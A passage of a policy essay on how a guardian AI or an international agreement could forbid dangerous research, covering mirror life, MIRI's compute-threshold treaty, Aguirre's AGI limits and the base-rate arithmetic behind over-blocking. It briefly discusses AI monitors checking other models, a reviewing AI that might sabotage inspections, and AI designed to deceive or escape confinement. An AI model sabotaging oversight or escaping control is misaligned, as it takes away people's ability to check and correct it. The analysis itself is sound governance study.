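The scientists who issued the warning do not believe that anyone is actively trying to make mirror bacteria, so for now the late ban has almost no downside and nobody has had to enforce it against a determined opponent. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises American policymakers to start early on legislation and treaties, which take a long time, and to treat countermeasures as "constrained contingencies". RAND, the research institute that published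 the strategy, gives its aim as preventing creation "by anyone, anywhere". The strategy puts prevention first, whereas Drexler's shield relied on defence and Peterson and colleagues thought defence easier than prevention.

### Comparing the possible lines

A feature makes a good stopping point if the danger requires it, most of the benefits don't, and outsiders can see when somebody is about to reach it. The table applies these three criteria to the lines above. Its entries depend on Phoenix and Drexler being right about manufacturing, and on Adamala and colleagues being right about mirror bacteria.

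| What the guardian would forbid | Necessary for the danger? | Cost to useful research | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nanotechnology | Yes | Very high; includes most of chemistry | Often, but there is too much to watch |
| Any self-replicating machine | For grey goo, but not for mass-produced weapons | Low, apart from some defences | Through inspection of the design |
| Only replicators that can live in nature | For grey goo, but not for mass-produced weapons | Very low | Poorly; there is no safe direct test |
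| All mirror molecules | Yes | High; includes drugs and diagnostic tests | Partly, through orders for unusual ingredients |
| A complete mirror system for making proteins | Yes | Disputed | Partly, through the same orders |
| A self-sustaining mirror cell | Yes | Very low | Poorly, and perhaps too late |

No line does well on all three. A line drawn closer to the finished danger blocks less research, but it is harder to see and leaves less time to act. For nanotechnology, a ban on any self-replicating machine looks better than the Foresight Institute's narrower rule, because an inspector can check whether a design copies itself without predicting what it might consume in a forest. The ban would also rule out some defensive machines, though a mandate could exempt those that depend on an artificial fuel.

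The choice is harder for mirror life. A ban on the complete mirror protein-making system would stop research some distance before a mirror cell, while still allowing the drugs that chemists can make without that system. Whether the ban is justified depends largely on how many useful mirror molecules chemists could never make without the system. Researchers can investigate that chemistry question without coming close to making a living mirror cell.

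Work on mirror life might become easier to detect. According to kz24.news, *The Economist* has called for countries to monitor orders for unusual biochemical components and to restrict AI systems that could help with the work. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay* proposes a polarised-light test for mirror organisms. A test that detected only handedness would presumably also react to a harmless mirror drug, so a guardian relying on it could raid a pharmaceutical company by mistake. The National Academies' workshop still listed detection among its open technical questions.

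All these lines exist because somebody recognised that a technology would be dangerous well before anyone could build it. Some of the scientists who recognised the danger of mirror life had been working toward it, and they published their conclusions knowing this might lead to restrictions on their own field. A guardian would depend on such warnings when a danger was too new to appear in its mandate. If it closed the laboratories involved after each warning, the next group of scientists would have a strong reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

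## Small steps toward artificial general intelligence

Chemists can list the steps that remain before a mirror cell, so a regulator can choose one and forbid it, but nobody can write such a list for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI models improve through a steady stream of modest papers, which might describe a slightly faster way to train a model or a better way to clean its training data. No single paper creates an AGI, so a guardian AI that judged each one alone would probably allow it, even though anyone who builds an AGI will probably have drawn on hundreds of these papers.

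Philosophers call this kind of problem the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a few grains into a heap, so repeating the step seems to prove that a million grains are not a heap either. The AI version starts from the premise that today's models cannot take over the world. If no single paper turns a model that cannot into one that can, then no number of papers will. A guardian that reasoned this way would permit all the research it was meant to prevent. It could also reason in reverse and forbid everything, because if the research behind an AGI is dangerous, and removing one paper never makes the rest safe, then the first paper was dangerous too.

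The puzzle is less serious for lawmakers than for logicians, because an arbitrary cut-off can still work. A speed limit can be useful even though driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at one kilometre per hour above it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, although a test of 151 kilotons is not meaningfully different.

Research papers stay in use and new ones build on them, so limiting the size of each step toward artificial general intelligence does not limit the total progress. A rule that limits the total has to apply where someone combines the steps. At present, that happens mostly in the training run, the long computation that sets a model's adjustable numbers.

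### The MIRI agreement

The most detailed attempt at such a rule comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that expects catastrophe if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. It revises the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website. The researchers admit that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

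The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI capable enough that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could enforce that definition by itself, for the reasons Hernández gave, so the draft also sets limits that inspectors can measure. Anyone who exceeds them without authorisation counts as trying to build a superintelligence, whatever they intended.

Under the agreement, countries would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would be on site and see the code and data. Anybody could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without approval. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that already existed when the agreement began. Developers have published many of these models, so nobody can take them back, but inspectors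 could still prevent large modifications.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do. They limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They also don't know how much computation would be dangerous, so they set the limit low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and would have exceeded the limit.

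A limit on hardware supports the limit on training. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. At a realistic speed, they would perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Somebody with unmonitored chips could therefore cross the lower threshold fairly easily, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.

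### What the agreement would restrict

Limits on training would not hold for long if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less computation. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but give three reasons for doing it here:

1. Algorithms improve gradually. On past trends, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year.
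2. Progress sometimes jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind present language models, cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, which is about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might get little warning of another such jump.
3. Somebody might make a quite different kind of AI work. It would probably need far less computation, and limits on chips would no longer stop it.

The earlier treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website restricted five kinds of research: any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models, research into AI beyond machine learning, training methods that spread the work over many places or suit consumer hardware, better ways to manufacture AI chips, and better chip designs. An international body would classify each restricted activity as "controlled" or "banned". Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to review.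 They would have to stop banned research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it.

The later draft keeps this division but has four categories. Research on other kinds of AI no longer has its own category and is restricted only if it would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. The drafters also narrowed the category on training methods, which now covers improvements to general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" its capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation it needs.

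The new wording leaves a lot of harmless work unrestricted, including research that would only cut a chatbot's electricity bill. But it is also more vulnerable to the sorites problem, because small advances can add up. Suppose a paper shows how to train a model with 10% less computation, which few people would call dramatic. If the savings multiply, eleven such papers would reduce the computation to less than a third, about as much as a typical year of past progress, and 44 would reduce a training run of 10^24 FLOP to below 10^22. The actual number of papers needed would be higher, because some of the methods would overlap. The earlier wording would have restricted all 44 papers, along with a large part of ordinary AI research.

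The agreement largely exempts narrow AI. It encourages work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, provided the work does not advance general cognitive abilities. The coalition's technical body could authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026, repeats the exemptions and gives medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation as examples. Scientific discovery is much broader than the other two. An AI that could make discoveries in any science, including computer science, would be close to what the agreement is meant to prevent.

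The later draft deals with small steps by adding a whitelist of approved AI techniques. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on the list, and inspectors would check the code before each run began. Nobody could use a method that saved a tenth of the computation in a large run until the technical body approved it, even if a researcher had published it lawfully. An unfamiliar method in the code would also be evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

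The whitelist is probably the best answer to the sorites problem in the agreement. Inspectors only compare the code with a list, so they don't have to guess where a paper might lead. Somebody still has to decide which techniques to add, but can do so after seeing how they work together. But the whitelist does not apply to runs below 10^22 FLOP, so it protects people only while those runs cannot produce anything dangerous.

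### How a threshold erodes

If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it has fallen by a factor of *r^t*. A task that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth as much, after ln(100) / ln(*r*) years.

Scher and colleagues use a 3-fold annual fall, which they take from Ho and colleagues (2024). In *Chapter 8* of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to recognise images at a given level of performance fell 2.5-fold a year. The 6-fold and 16-fold rates in the table are hypothetical, and show how much sooner the thresholds would fail if progress were faster.

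| Annual fall in computation needed | Time for a 10^24 FLOP task to need only 10^22 | Time for a 16-chip task to need only one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |

The drafters chose the 10^24 limit in 2025. At the 3-fold rate, a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 would fit under it one year later, so the limit would already permit a model that it originally excluded. Scher and colleagues expected this, and the technical body could lower the thresholds. Its head could do so immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

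If the limits keep falling, they will eventually cover home computers. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. At the 3-fold rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to the level of a home computer after about three and a half to five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to do so even if they could. A guardian AI with the surveillance Goertzel imagined might be able to, but people would then lose their privacy before they lost the protection of the limits.

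All these dates are uncertain because they extrapolate from a past average. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at small and large scales. A method that saves a lot of computation in an enormous model may save much less at 10^22 FLOP, in which case the lower threshold would last longer than the table suggests. But another advance as large as the transformer would immediately cut almost two years from the 4.2.

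The table also assumes that research continues at its usual pace, which the agreement is meant to prevent. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If progress were proportional to effort, a cut to 10 per cent would stretch 4.2 years to 42. He calls his estimate speculative, and progress may not be proportional to effort, since the few people who carried on might be unusually able or determined. Still, the calculation shows that a ban could be useful even if some people broke it. If the danger lies in the total amount of research, slowing its growth helps, and one missed paper would not ruin everything, contrary to what the sorites suggests.

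Inspectors would have trouble finding people who continued the research. Scher reports a 2025 analysis by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the new algorithms in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had been developed with less computing power than eight H100s. The agreement would let anybody own twice that much without monitoring, and Scher knows of no way to find all such clusters reliably. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers who wanted to advance the frontier would need more chips, which are easier to detect. They could also try to use the large monitored clusters, where the whitelist would apply.

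### Criteria for a single project

*What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, summarised the research article as a committee that decides what counts as AGI research, which is then banned. Benson-Tilsen had no better plan, but he suggested some criteria the committee could use, calling them bad ideas that might prompt better ones. The committee could require researchers to declare a specific task, such as predicting protein interactions. It could require them to show, by removing parts of the system, that the system depends on knowledge of that one field. Or it could ban any system that works well when other researchers copy it into another field.

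The transformer is a hard test for all three criteria. The Google researchers who introduced it in 2017 were working mainly on machine translation, so they could have declared a specific task. The committee could have argued over whether the design depended on knowledge of that field, since the network needed many translated sentences to learn from, but its designers had built in hardly anything about language. It would have failed the third criterion, because others later used the same design for images and much else. But to find that out in 2017, the committee would have had to try it in other fields, which would have meant doing some of the research it wanted to prevent.

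AlphaGo shows how quickly a verdict can become outdated. DeepMind's program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning partly from records of human games, so a committee might reasonably have concluded that it depended on human knowledge of Go. But in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became a stronger player without any human games, and a successor then learned chess and shogi by the same general method. The committee could have banned the successor, but by then other researchers would have known how to extend AlphaGo Zero's method to other games.

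The criteria work better for AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A committee would permit it under all three, as most people would want, because it has a clear task, relies heavily on biological data, and cannot do unrelated tasks such as driving a car. But its designers borrowed the transformer's attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh the relations between parts of its input. If the committee had banned the transformer in 2017 because it worked in too many fields, biologists might have waited longer for AlphaFold 2.

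A ban on all research that transfers between fields would also cover some safety research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training then favours the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems follow human wishes, but it works for nearly any task and helped turn language models into useful products. The MIRI agreement is supposed to give scientists time to learn how to make a superintelligence safe, and the ban would take away some of the methods they might use.

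Benson-Tilsen also suggested that researchers should have to explain why their work is promising, with reasons specific to their field. This requirement would be easy to check but hard to apply to an unexpected discovery. His other ideas included banning a system if testers could use it for certain forbidden tasks, and banning searches through very rich spaces of possible algorithms. Testing happens only after somebody has built the system, and a ban on searches would need a definition of "rich".

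One of the drafters replied that they did not have good answers about the details of the research article and might spend a couple of months on them. Scher's later paper lists 28 ways to verify a ban on AI research, from protecting whistleblowers to reviewing code, but leaves open which research the ban would cover. How to verify a ban depends partly on what it covers. Scher notes that inspectors could enforce a ban on all new training by learning to tell training from the ordinary use of a model, but that most realistic definitions of banned research would be harder to check by monitoring chips.

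In his 2024 post, Benson-Tilsen considered a ban based on purpose. A government could make it illegal to conspire to create an AGI, or to pay somebody whose job description mentions creating one. Courts already judge intentions in murder trials. He also presumed that the authorities would shut down a company founded to blow up a city with a nuclear bomb, even if its staff had only done mathematics on a whiteboard.

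A test of purpose works well for small steps, because a company that plans to combine them has that plan from the beginning. The test would currently be easy to apply to the largest developers. Aguirre points out that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all began with the specific aim of developing AGI. After a ban, they would describe their aims differently. Benson-Tilsen worried that developers might present a "generalist scientist" as a mere tool, which would give them plausible deniability. The exemption for scientific discovery in the MIRI agreement could give them the same excuse. Benson-Tilsen still expected that even a ban people could evade would slow the work, since researchers generally want to publish and to feel that society approves of what they do.

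### Aguirre's three properties

In *Chapter 4* of his essay, Aguirre writes that AGI has never been particularly well defined. He proposes to define it by three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (competence across many kinds of task) and intelligence (skill at cognitive tasks). Full AGI would match or exceed the best humans in all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but too narrow to count as AGI, and a brilliant general adviser that cannot act on its own doesn't count either.

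Aguirre divides AI development into work that governments must prohibit and work they must manage. The prohibited category is mainly a runaway to superintelligence, and he wants it defined as precisely as possible. In a note he adds that it would be wise to forbid AI that replicates and evolves, can improve itself autonomously, is deliberately deceptive, or is designed to escape confinement. He would leave powerful general AI outside the prohibited category to regulators, because it has too many grey areas for a precise rule.

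Aguirre's rule for the prohibited part would limit the total computation behind any output of an AI system to 10^27 FLOP, which was more than anybody had used in 2025, and the system's speed to 10^20 FLOP per second. The limit on total computation is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, so at the 3-fold rate it would take a little over six years for work at Aguirre's limit to fit under MIRI's present one. Aguirre admits that computation is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and that the limit probably won't prevent a dangerous AGI unless it is quite low. He writes that such a limit would not stay useful for very long if the 2.5-fold trend in image recognition also held for the most capable systems.

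For AGI itself he therefore relies on liability as well. Companies that build systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they had taken every precaution, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A company could avoid the strictest rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive. This gives developers a lot of room to keep improving products such as protein models, which remain narrow no matter how many papers make them more accurate.

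But the three properties are not equally hard to add. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that autonomy lagged behind the other two and that major companies were concentrating on it. Once a model is highly general and intelligent, making it act independently might take only modest further engineering. The permitted system would then be one step from the forbidden one, much as a ban on mirror cells alone would leave someone only one step to take in secret.

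AGI might also arise without anyone building a system with all three properties. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), from researchers at Google, describes how it might emerge from the interaction of many AI agents that each fall short of AGI. Together the agents could do things that none could do alone, as people do in companies. Each developer might then comply with a limit on training while the agents together exceeded it. Aguirre's speed limit would help when the agents run as one connected system, since he counts connected networks together. It would be harder to apply if the agents belonged to different owners and only traded with one another.

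### A line that moves with the guardian

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* ties the limit to the guardian's own strength, whereas the proposals above fix a limit and rely on somebody to adjust it. The night-watchman would stop or audit only comparably powerful rivals with different aims, so other people could develop weaker AI. To avoid holding AI back permanently, the night-watchman would have a duty to improve itself, or build stronger versions of itself, and raise the limit as it did so.

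This limit avoids much of the problem of deciding which small step is one too many. A thousand small improvements are acceptable if the guardian has improved by at least as much, because only its lead over the strongest rival matters. The limit remains useful when algorithms change, and people eventually get most of the benefits of better AI, though always some time after the guardian does.

To keep its lead, the guardian would have to improve at least as fast as the research it permits, or forbid more research. Suppose a rival would need 100 times the computation it has now to match the guardian. If the rival's methods become three times as efficient each year and the guardian doesn't improve, the lead disappears in 4.2 years, even if the rival adds no hardware. The guardian would also need resources, which the author suggests it could earn by taking part in the world economy.

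Goertzel's AI Nanny could not follow this policy because its second goal, included for safety, strongly inhibits it from rapidly changing its own intelligence. The night-watchman proposal instead assumes that researchers have largely solved the problem of giving an AI reliable aims. MIRI's drafters think present developers are not on track to solve it in time. If the drafters are right, every improvement to the guardian would carry the risk that the guardian is meant to prevent.

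Unlike a computation threshold, the relative line also requires the guardian to forecast how capable a model will be, to decide whether training it might create a comparable rival. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that humans cannot yet make such forecasts reliably. A superintelligence would presumably do better, but there is no agreed measure of "comparably powerful", so a company whose project it stopped would find the decision hard to check. Some models far too weak to threaten the guardian could still help someone kill a great many people. The night-watchman's separate duty to prevent bioterrorism would have to cover that danger.

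### When AI systems do the research

Most of these rules assume that humans take the small steps. But Scher points out that the leading AI companies are trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers. People are still important to that work, though he thinks the balance will probably shift considerably toward AI systems within the next several years. He expects that AI systems would probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement entered into force.

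That would weaken an assumption of the MIRI agreement. Its drafters wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. Inspectors could therefore focus on new training and let people keep using existing models. If those models can now do useful research, letting people run them also lets the small steps continue.

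Automating AI research would also make verification harder. At present a secret project usually needs both experts and computing power. Scher estimates that the people who matter to frontier AI research number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Once AI systems can do the experts' work, a secret project will need only computing power, because anyone with enough chips can copy a model as often as they like. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge for verification.

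Inspectors have one advantage, because closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring a person. Scher suggests using classifiers to monitor the inputs and outputs of AI models, and stopping any models that work on forbidden research. Another AI could review all the code at high-risk companies and report only apparent violations. This is close to the everyday work of a guardian AI and has some of the same weaknesses. The reviewing AI would need a definition of forbidden research, and it would have to be competent, resistant to manipulation, and not trying to sabotage the inspections itself.

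A guardian might also have to change what it counts as one piece of research. A committee can review a paper or a research plan because a person has decided what belongs in it. An AI system might try thousands of small changes to a training method and keep the ones that help, without anybody writing a plan or a paper. A guardian could examine every change, but each would look even less significant than a human researcher's paper. It would do better to judge the whole series by how much it had improved the model, although it could do this only after the improvement had been made.

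A less arbitrary cut-off would be just before a model can do AI research well enough to keep improving AI without people, which is where Scher and colleagues want to halt progress. As an example of how to enforce this, Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. The rule would probably also make models less useful for ordinary programming. The tests would not be conclusive, because evaluators cannot yet establish an upper bound on what a model can do. And if models already do part of a company's research, the rule would come too late to prevent their development, and the company would have to stop using them for that work or give them up.

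## Judging a single project when its results are unknown

A guardian judging a series of AI experiments could measure how much the model had improved. But it would have to judge most research before the work began, when nobody knew the results. It could then only estimate how likely a project was to be dangerous, and its designers would have to decide how high that probability must be before it steps in. Even very good estimates lead to a great deal of over-blocking, mostly for arithmetical reasons.

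### An unexpected result and an unexpected use

In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a mousepox virus they had altered unexpectedly killed even mice that had been vaccinated against mousepox. They had hoped to use the virus to control the mouse population, so a guardian reading their original plan would have seen a pest-control project. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) explains that people feared somebody might alter smallpox in a similar way and defeat the human vaccine.

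Experts disagree about whether a better-informed reader would have foreseen more. In *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted*, Müllbacher and Lobigs (2001) argue that one would have. They worked at the same institution, and Lewis and colleagues report that they thought nobody should have attempted the experiment. But they grant in the letter that changes in the virulence of modified viruses are "generally hard to predict", and they wrote it when they already knew the result. A fair test would have required them to pick out this experiment beforehand from all the others that looked equally worrying but turned out not to be dangerous.

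The second case involved no surprising result. The organisers of a Swiss arms control conference asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to search for new drugs, to speak about how people might misuse such software. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company took a program that normally penalised toxicity and made it reward toxicity instead. Within hours the program had generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent. Nobody made any of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that the exercise therefore showed how easily someone could redirect the method, but not that the new molecules were as toxic as predicted.

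The software had worked as its makers intended, and a perfect forecast of its performance would have described a useful medical tool. The danger came from what someone else might want to do with it. The company's researchers had spent decades working on human health, and wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us". To foresee it, a guardian would have had to predict people's behaviour as well as the chemistry. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* warns that this is hard "without extraordinary insight into the minds and plans of nefarious actors". A guardian with worldwide surveillance might have some of that insight into people who are already plotting, but published knowledge will also be available to people who only start plotting in ten years.

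### Could anyone have foreseen it?

The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope argued in 2009 that bans on science generally run into this problem. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) summarises their objections: countries cannot enforce a ban internationally, legislators write imprecise definitions, the laws go out of date, politicians may use them to serve narrow interests, and nobody can predict which scientific advances will have harmful applications. A guardian AI could presumably enforce a ban everywhere and update it quickly, but its power would not help it predict what an experiment would find.

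Marchant and Pope stressed that research can have unexpected benefits as well as unexpected dangers. In 1889 two German scientists studying digestion removed a dog's pancreas and found that the dog developed diabetes, which led later researchers to insulin. Ian Wilmut wanted to copy sheep that made medically useful proteins, and his cloned sheep, Dolly, brought human cloning closer. Marchant and Pope also observed that people can imagine a horrendous result from many studies, perhaps most. A guardian that stopped every such study would therefore stop most of science. They concluded that the law should forbid research only in extreme cases, and then as narrowly as possible.

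The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi took a stronger view. *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?* quotes his 1962 claim that science advances "only by essentially unpredictable steps" and that its practical consequences are therefore "doubly unpredictable". Another chemist, Frederick Soddy, disagreed, and his record is some evidence against Polanyi. In a 1904 lecture, four decades before Hiroshima, Soddy speculated that the energy in atoms might one day serve as a weapon. But he foresaw a danger in a whole field and could not have named the experiments that would lead to it.

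One reply is that a more intelligent overseer might see dangers that human experts miss. Goertzel's comparison with a person supervising chimps suggests this, although he made it about inventions cleverer than the Nanny. The reply is plausible when the clues already exist. If Müllbacher and Lobigs were right, the mousepox result followed from immunology that other people had published, and a machine that had read all of it would have had an advantage over a team thinking about mice. Intelligence helps much less when the answer depends on a fact that nobody has measured and existing theory doesn't settle, because the guardian would then need the experiment's result to decide whether to allow the experiment.

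The guardian might be able to predict some of a project's results by simulation. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports that AI models trained on biological data can increasingly predict results that used to require work with animals, such as which hosts a virus can infect. But a guardian that could reliably tell which changes would make a virus dangerous would contain much of the knowledge it was supposed to keep from people. Thieves would want it, and it could not fully explain a refusal to a virologist without revealing some of that knowledge.

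Officials have occasionally written forecasts that others could later compare with the results. *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification using annotated sequences* describes one about EcoHealth Alliance's hybrid coronaviruses. NIH did not expect the modified viruses to be more transmissible or more virulent in humans, so it decided that the 2017 framework did not apply. Some of the viruses then proved more virulent than the original strain in animals altered to resemble humans in certain ways. This result doesn't strictly refute the forecast, since the animals were not people, but NIH had not led anyone to expect it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, turned down a similar proposal from the same organisation.

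### How well AI models predict research

Researchers have started to measure how well current AI models forecast scientific results. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were right between 14 and 26 per cent of the time, and human experts about 20 per cent. Some of the best models beat the experts, but neither group was nearly accurate enough to justify closing a laboratory.

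The experts were much better than the models at judging which of their own predictions were reliable. They were right about 5 per cent of the time when they thought nobody could predict the outcome without doing the experiment, and about 80 per cent of the time when they thought it highly predictable. The models were right around 20 per cent of the time, however confident they were. A forecaster is called calibrated if events to which it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration matters more to a guardian than raw accuracy, because a guardian that could identify its unreliable forecasts could ask for more evidence before relying on them.

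Predictions about AI research look a little better, though the questions are easier. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave a system two ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The system was right 63.6 per cent of the time in one test, against 50 per cent for guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models to make the same kind of choice for particular benchmarks. A guardian would usually have to judge whether a single idea might lead to disaster, without a second idea to compare it with. Even if it had two, the one that scored worse on a benchmark might be more dangerous.

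Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, tested a different skill. They gave models a research community's literature up to a certain date, asked for up to five ideas the community would pursue next, and compared these with later papers. The smaller Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1, but they also made broader forecasts, which are more likely to match some later paper. Li and colleagues could not tell how much of the advantage came from this. Anyone testing a guardian would need to watch for the same effect, because a vague warning such as "work on this virus may prove harmful" will come true more often than a precise one but help much less in deciding which project to stop.

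Newer models may do better on all these tests. But the tests cover ordinary outcomes, which are common enough to count, while a guardian would have to predict catastrophes from few or no examples. Checking whether its one-in-a-million forecasts were calibrated would require letting many millions of projects go ahead and tracking what happened.

### Thirty dangerous projects among three million

Suppose, though, that a guardian has become a far better judge than any of these systems, and that it stops 99 per cent of dangerous projects and allows 99 per cent of harmless ones. Suppose also that researchers worldwide start 3 million projects a year, of which 30 are dangerous.

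Suppose a guardian AI judges 3 million research projects in an average year, of which 30 are dangerous, and it classifies 99 per cent of each kind correctly. It would catch 29.7 of the 30 dangerous projects, but it would also stop 1 per cent of the 2,999,970 harmless ones, which is about 30,000. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct, even though the guardian is rarely wrong about any particular project. This is because the base rate, the share of all projects that are truly dangerous, is one in 100,000, so 1 per cent of the harmless projects is still about a thousand times the number of dangerous ones.

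In general, if the base rate is *p*, the guardian catches a share *s* of the dangerous projects and wrongly stops a share *f* of the harmless ones, then

share of alarms that are correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Raising *s* from 99 to 100 per cent would hardly change the result. To make even half the alarms correct, the guardian would have to reduce *f* to about one in 100,000, which means judging 99.999 per cent of harmless projects correctly.

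Thirty is an invented number, and the real number is hard to find. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collects figures on how often human reviewers flag research. From a sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to American Society for Microbiology journals, editors sent 3 for extra biosecurity review. The Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as having dual-use potential, and rejected none of them for that reason. At the Nature rate, reviewers would flag about 1,100 of 3 million projects, compared with the guardian's 30,000.

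Human reviewers thus over-block far less than the imaginary guardian, but this doesn't make them better judges. Rappert notes that people widely accept that almost any knowledge in the life sciences could serve a destructive purpose, and he suggests that reviewers find so little danger partly because of how they look for it. Little is also known about how the reviews turned out. The figures measure how often editors worried, and the true base rate of dangerous research could be higher or lower.

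### The probability at which to stop a project

Whether 30,000 false alarms are too many depends on what the mistakes cost. Let *B* be the benefit that people lose when the guardian stops a harmless project, and *H* the harm they suffer when it allows a dangerous one. If the probability that a project is dangerous is *p*, then stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*, and allowing it has an expected cost of *pH*. On average, stopping is cheaper when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the case when

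*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the guardian should stop a project that is more likely than not to be dangerous. But if *H* is a million times *B*, the probability of danger at which it should stop a project falls from one half to about one in a million.

Even if a guardian that follows this rule is perfectly calibrated, most of the projects it stops will be harmless. Of the projects it gives a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, 999 in every 1,000 are harmless, but it stops them all because that probability is far above one in a million. Among the projects it rates at one in 100,000, it stops 99,999 harmless ones for each dangerous one. Better forecasting would sort some of these projects into safer and riskier groups. Until then, the guardian would over-block even though its estimates were accurate, because its designers had told it how much worse it is to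 allow a dangerous project than to stop a harmless one.

The rule also reverses the burden of proof. With 30 dangerous projects in 3 million, the average project has a one in 100,000 chance of being dangerous, ten times the threshold. A guardian that knew nothing else about a project would have to stop it. The 99 per cent judge can let some projects proceed, since a project it clears has only about one chance in ten million of being dangerous. But a judge that was right 90 per cent of the time would miss 3 dangerous projects among the 2.7 million it cleared, or 1.1 in a million. That is still above the threshold, so on these numbers the rule would require a guardian with 90 per cent accuracy to shut down all research.

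Different numbers give the opposite answer. If a dangerous project came along only once in about 330 years, the base rate would be one in a billion. An alarm from the 99 per cent judge would then mean a probability of about one in ten million, and the guardian should ignore it. Thirty dangerous projects a year is certainly too high if "dangerous" means sure to destroy civilisation, because civilisation is still here. But extinction would be much more than a million times worse than losing an average research project, which lowers the threshold for stopping one. The values that reasonable people might choose vary enough to change the result from stopping everything to stopping nothing.

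### When stopping a project is dangerous too

Some research protects people from catastrophe, so stopping it can sacrifice more than the ordinary benefits considered so far. According to Lewis and colleagues, some experts thought the mousepox paper had helped the security field, because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough against smallpox and prompted work on drugs. A guardian that stopped the experiment would have prevented the danger it created, but the field would also have lost that warning.

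Suppose that stopping a project raises the chance of an equally large disaster from another source by *d*. The expected cost of stopping it is now (1 − *p*)*B* + *dH*, and the guardian should stop it only when

*p* > (*B* + *dH*) / (*B* + *H*).

If *H* is a million times *B* and *d* is one in 100,000, then *dH* is ten times *B*, and the threshold rises from one to eleven in a million. The average project, at ten in a million, would now fall just below it. The table shows how the two thresholds change as the stakes grow.

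| Harm *H* compared with benefit *B* | Threshold if stopping costs only *B* | Threshold if stopping also adds *d* = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 999 in a million | 1,009 in a million |
| 1 million times | 1 in a million | 11 in a million |
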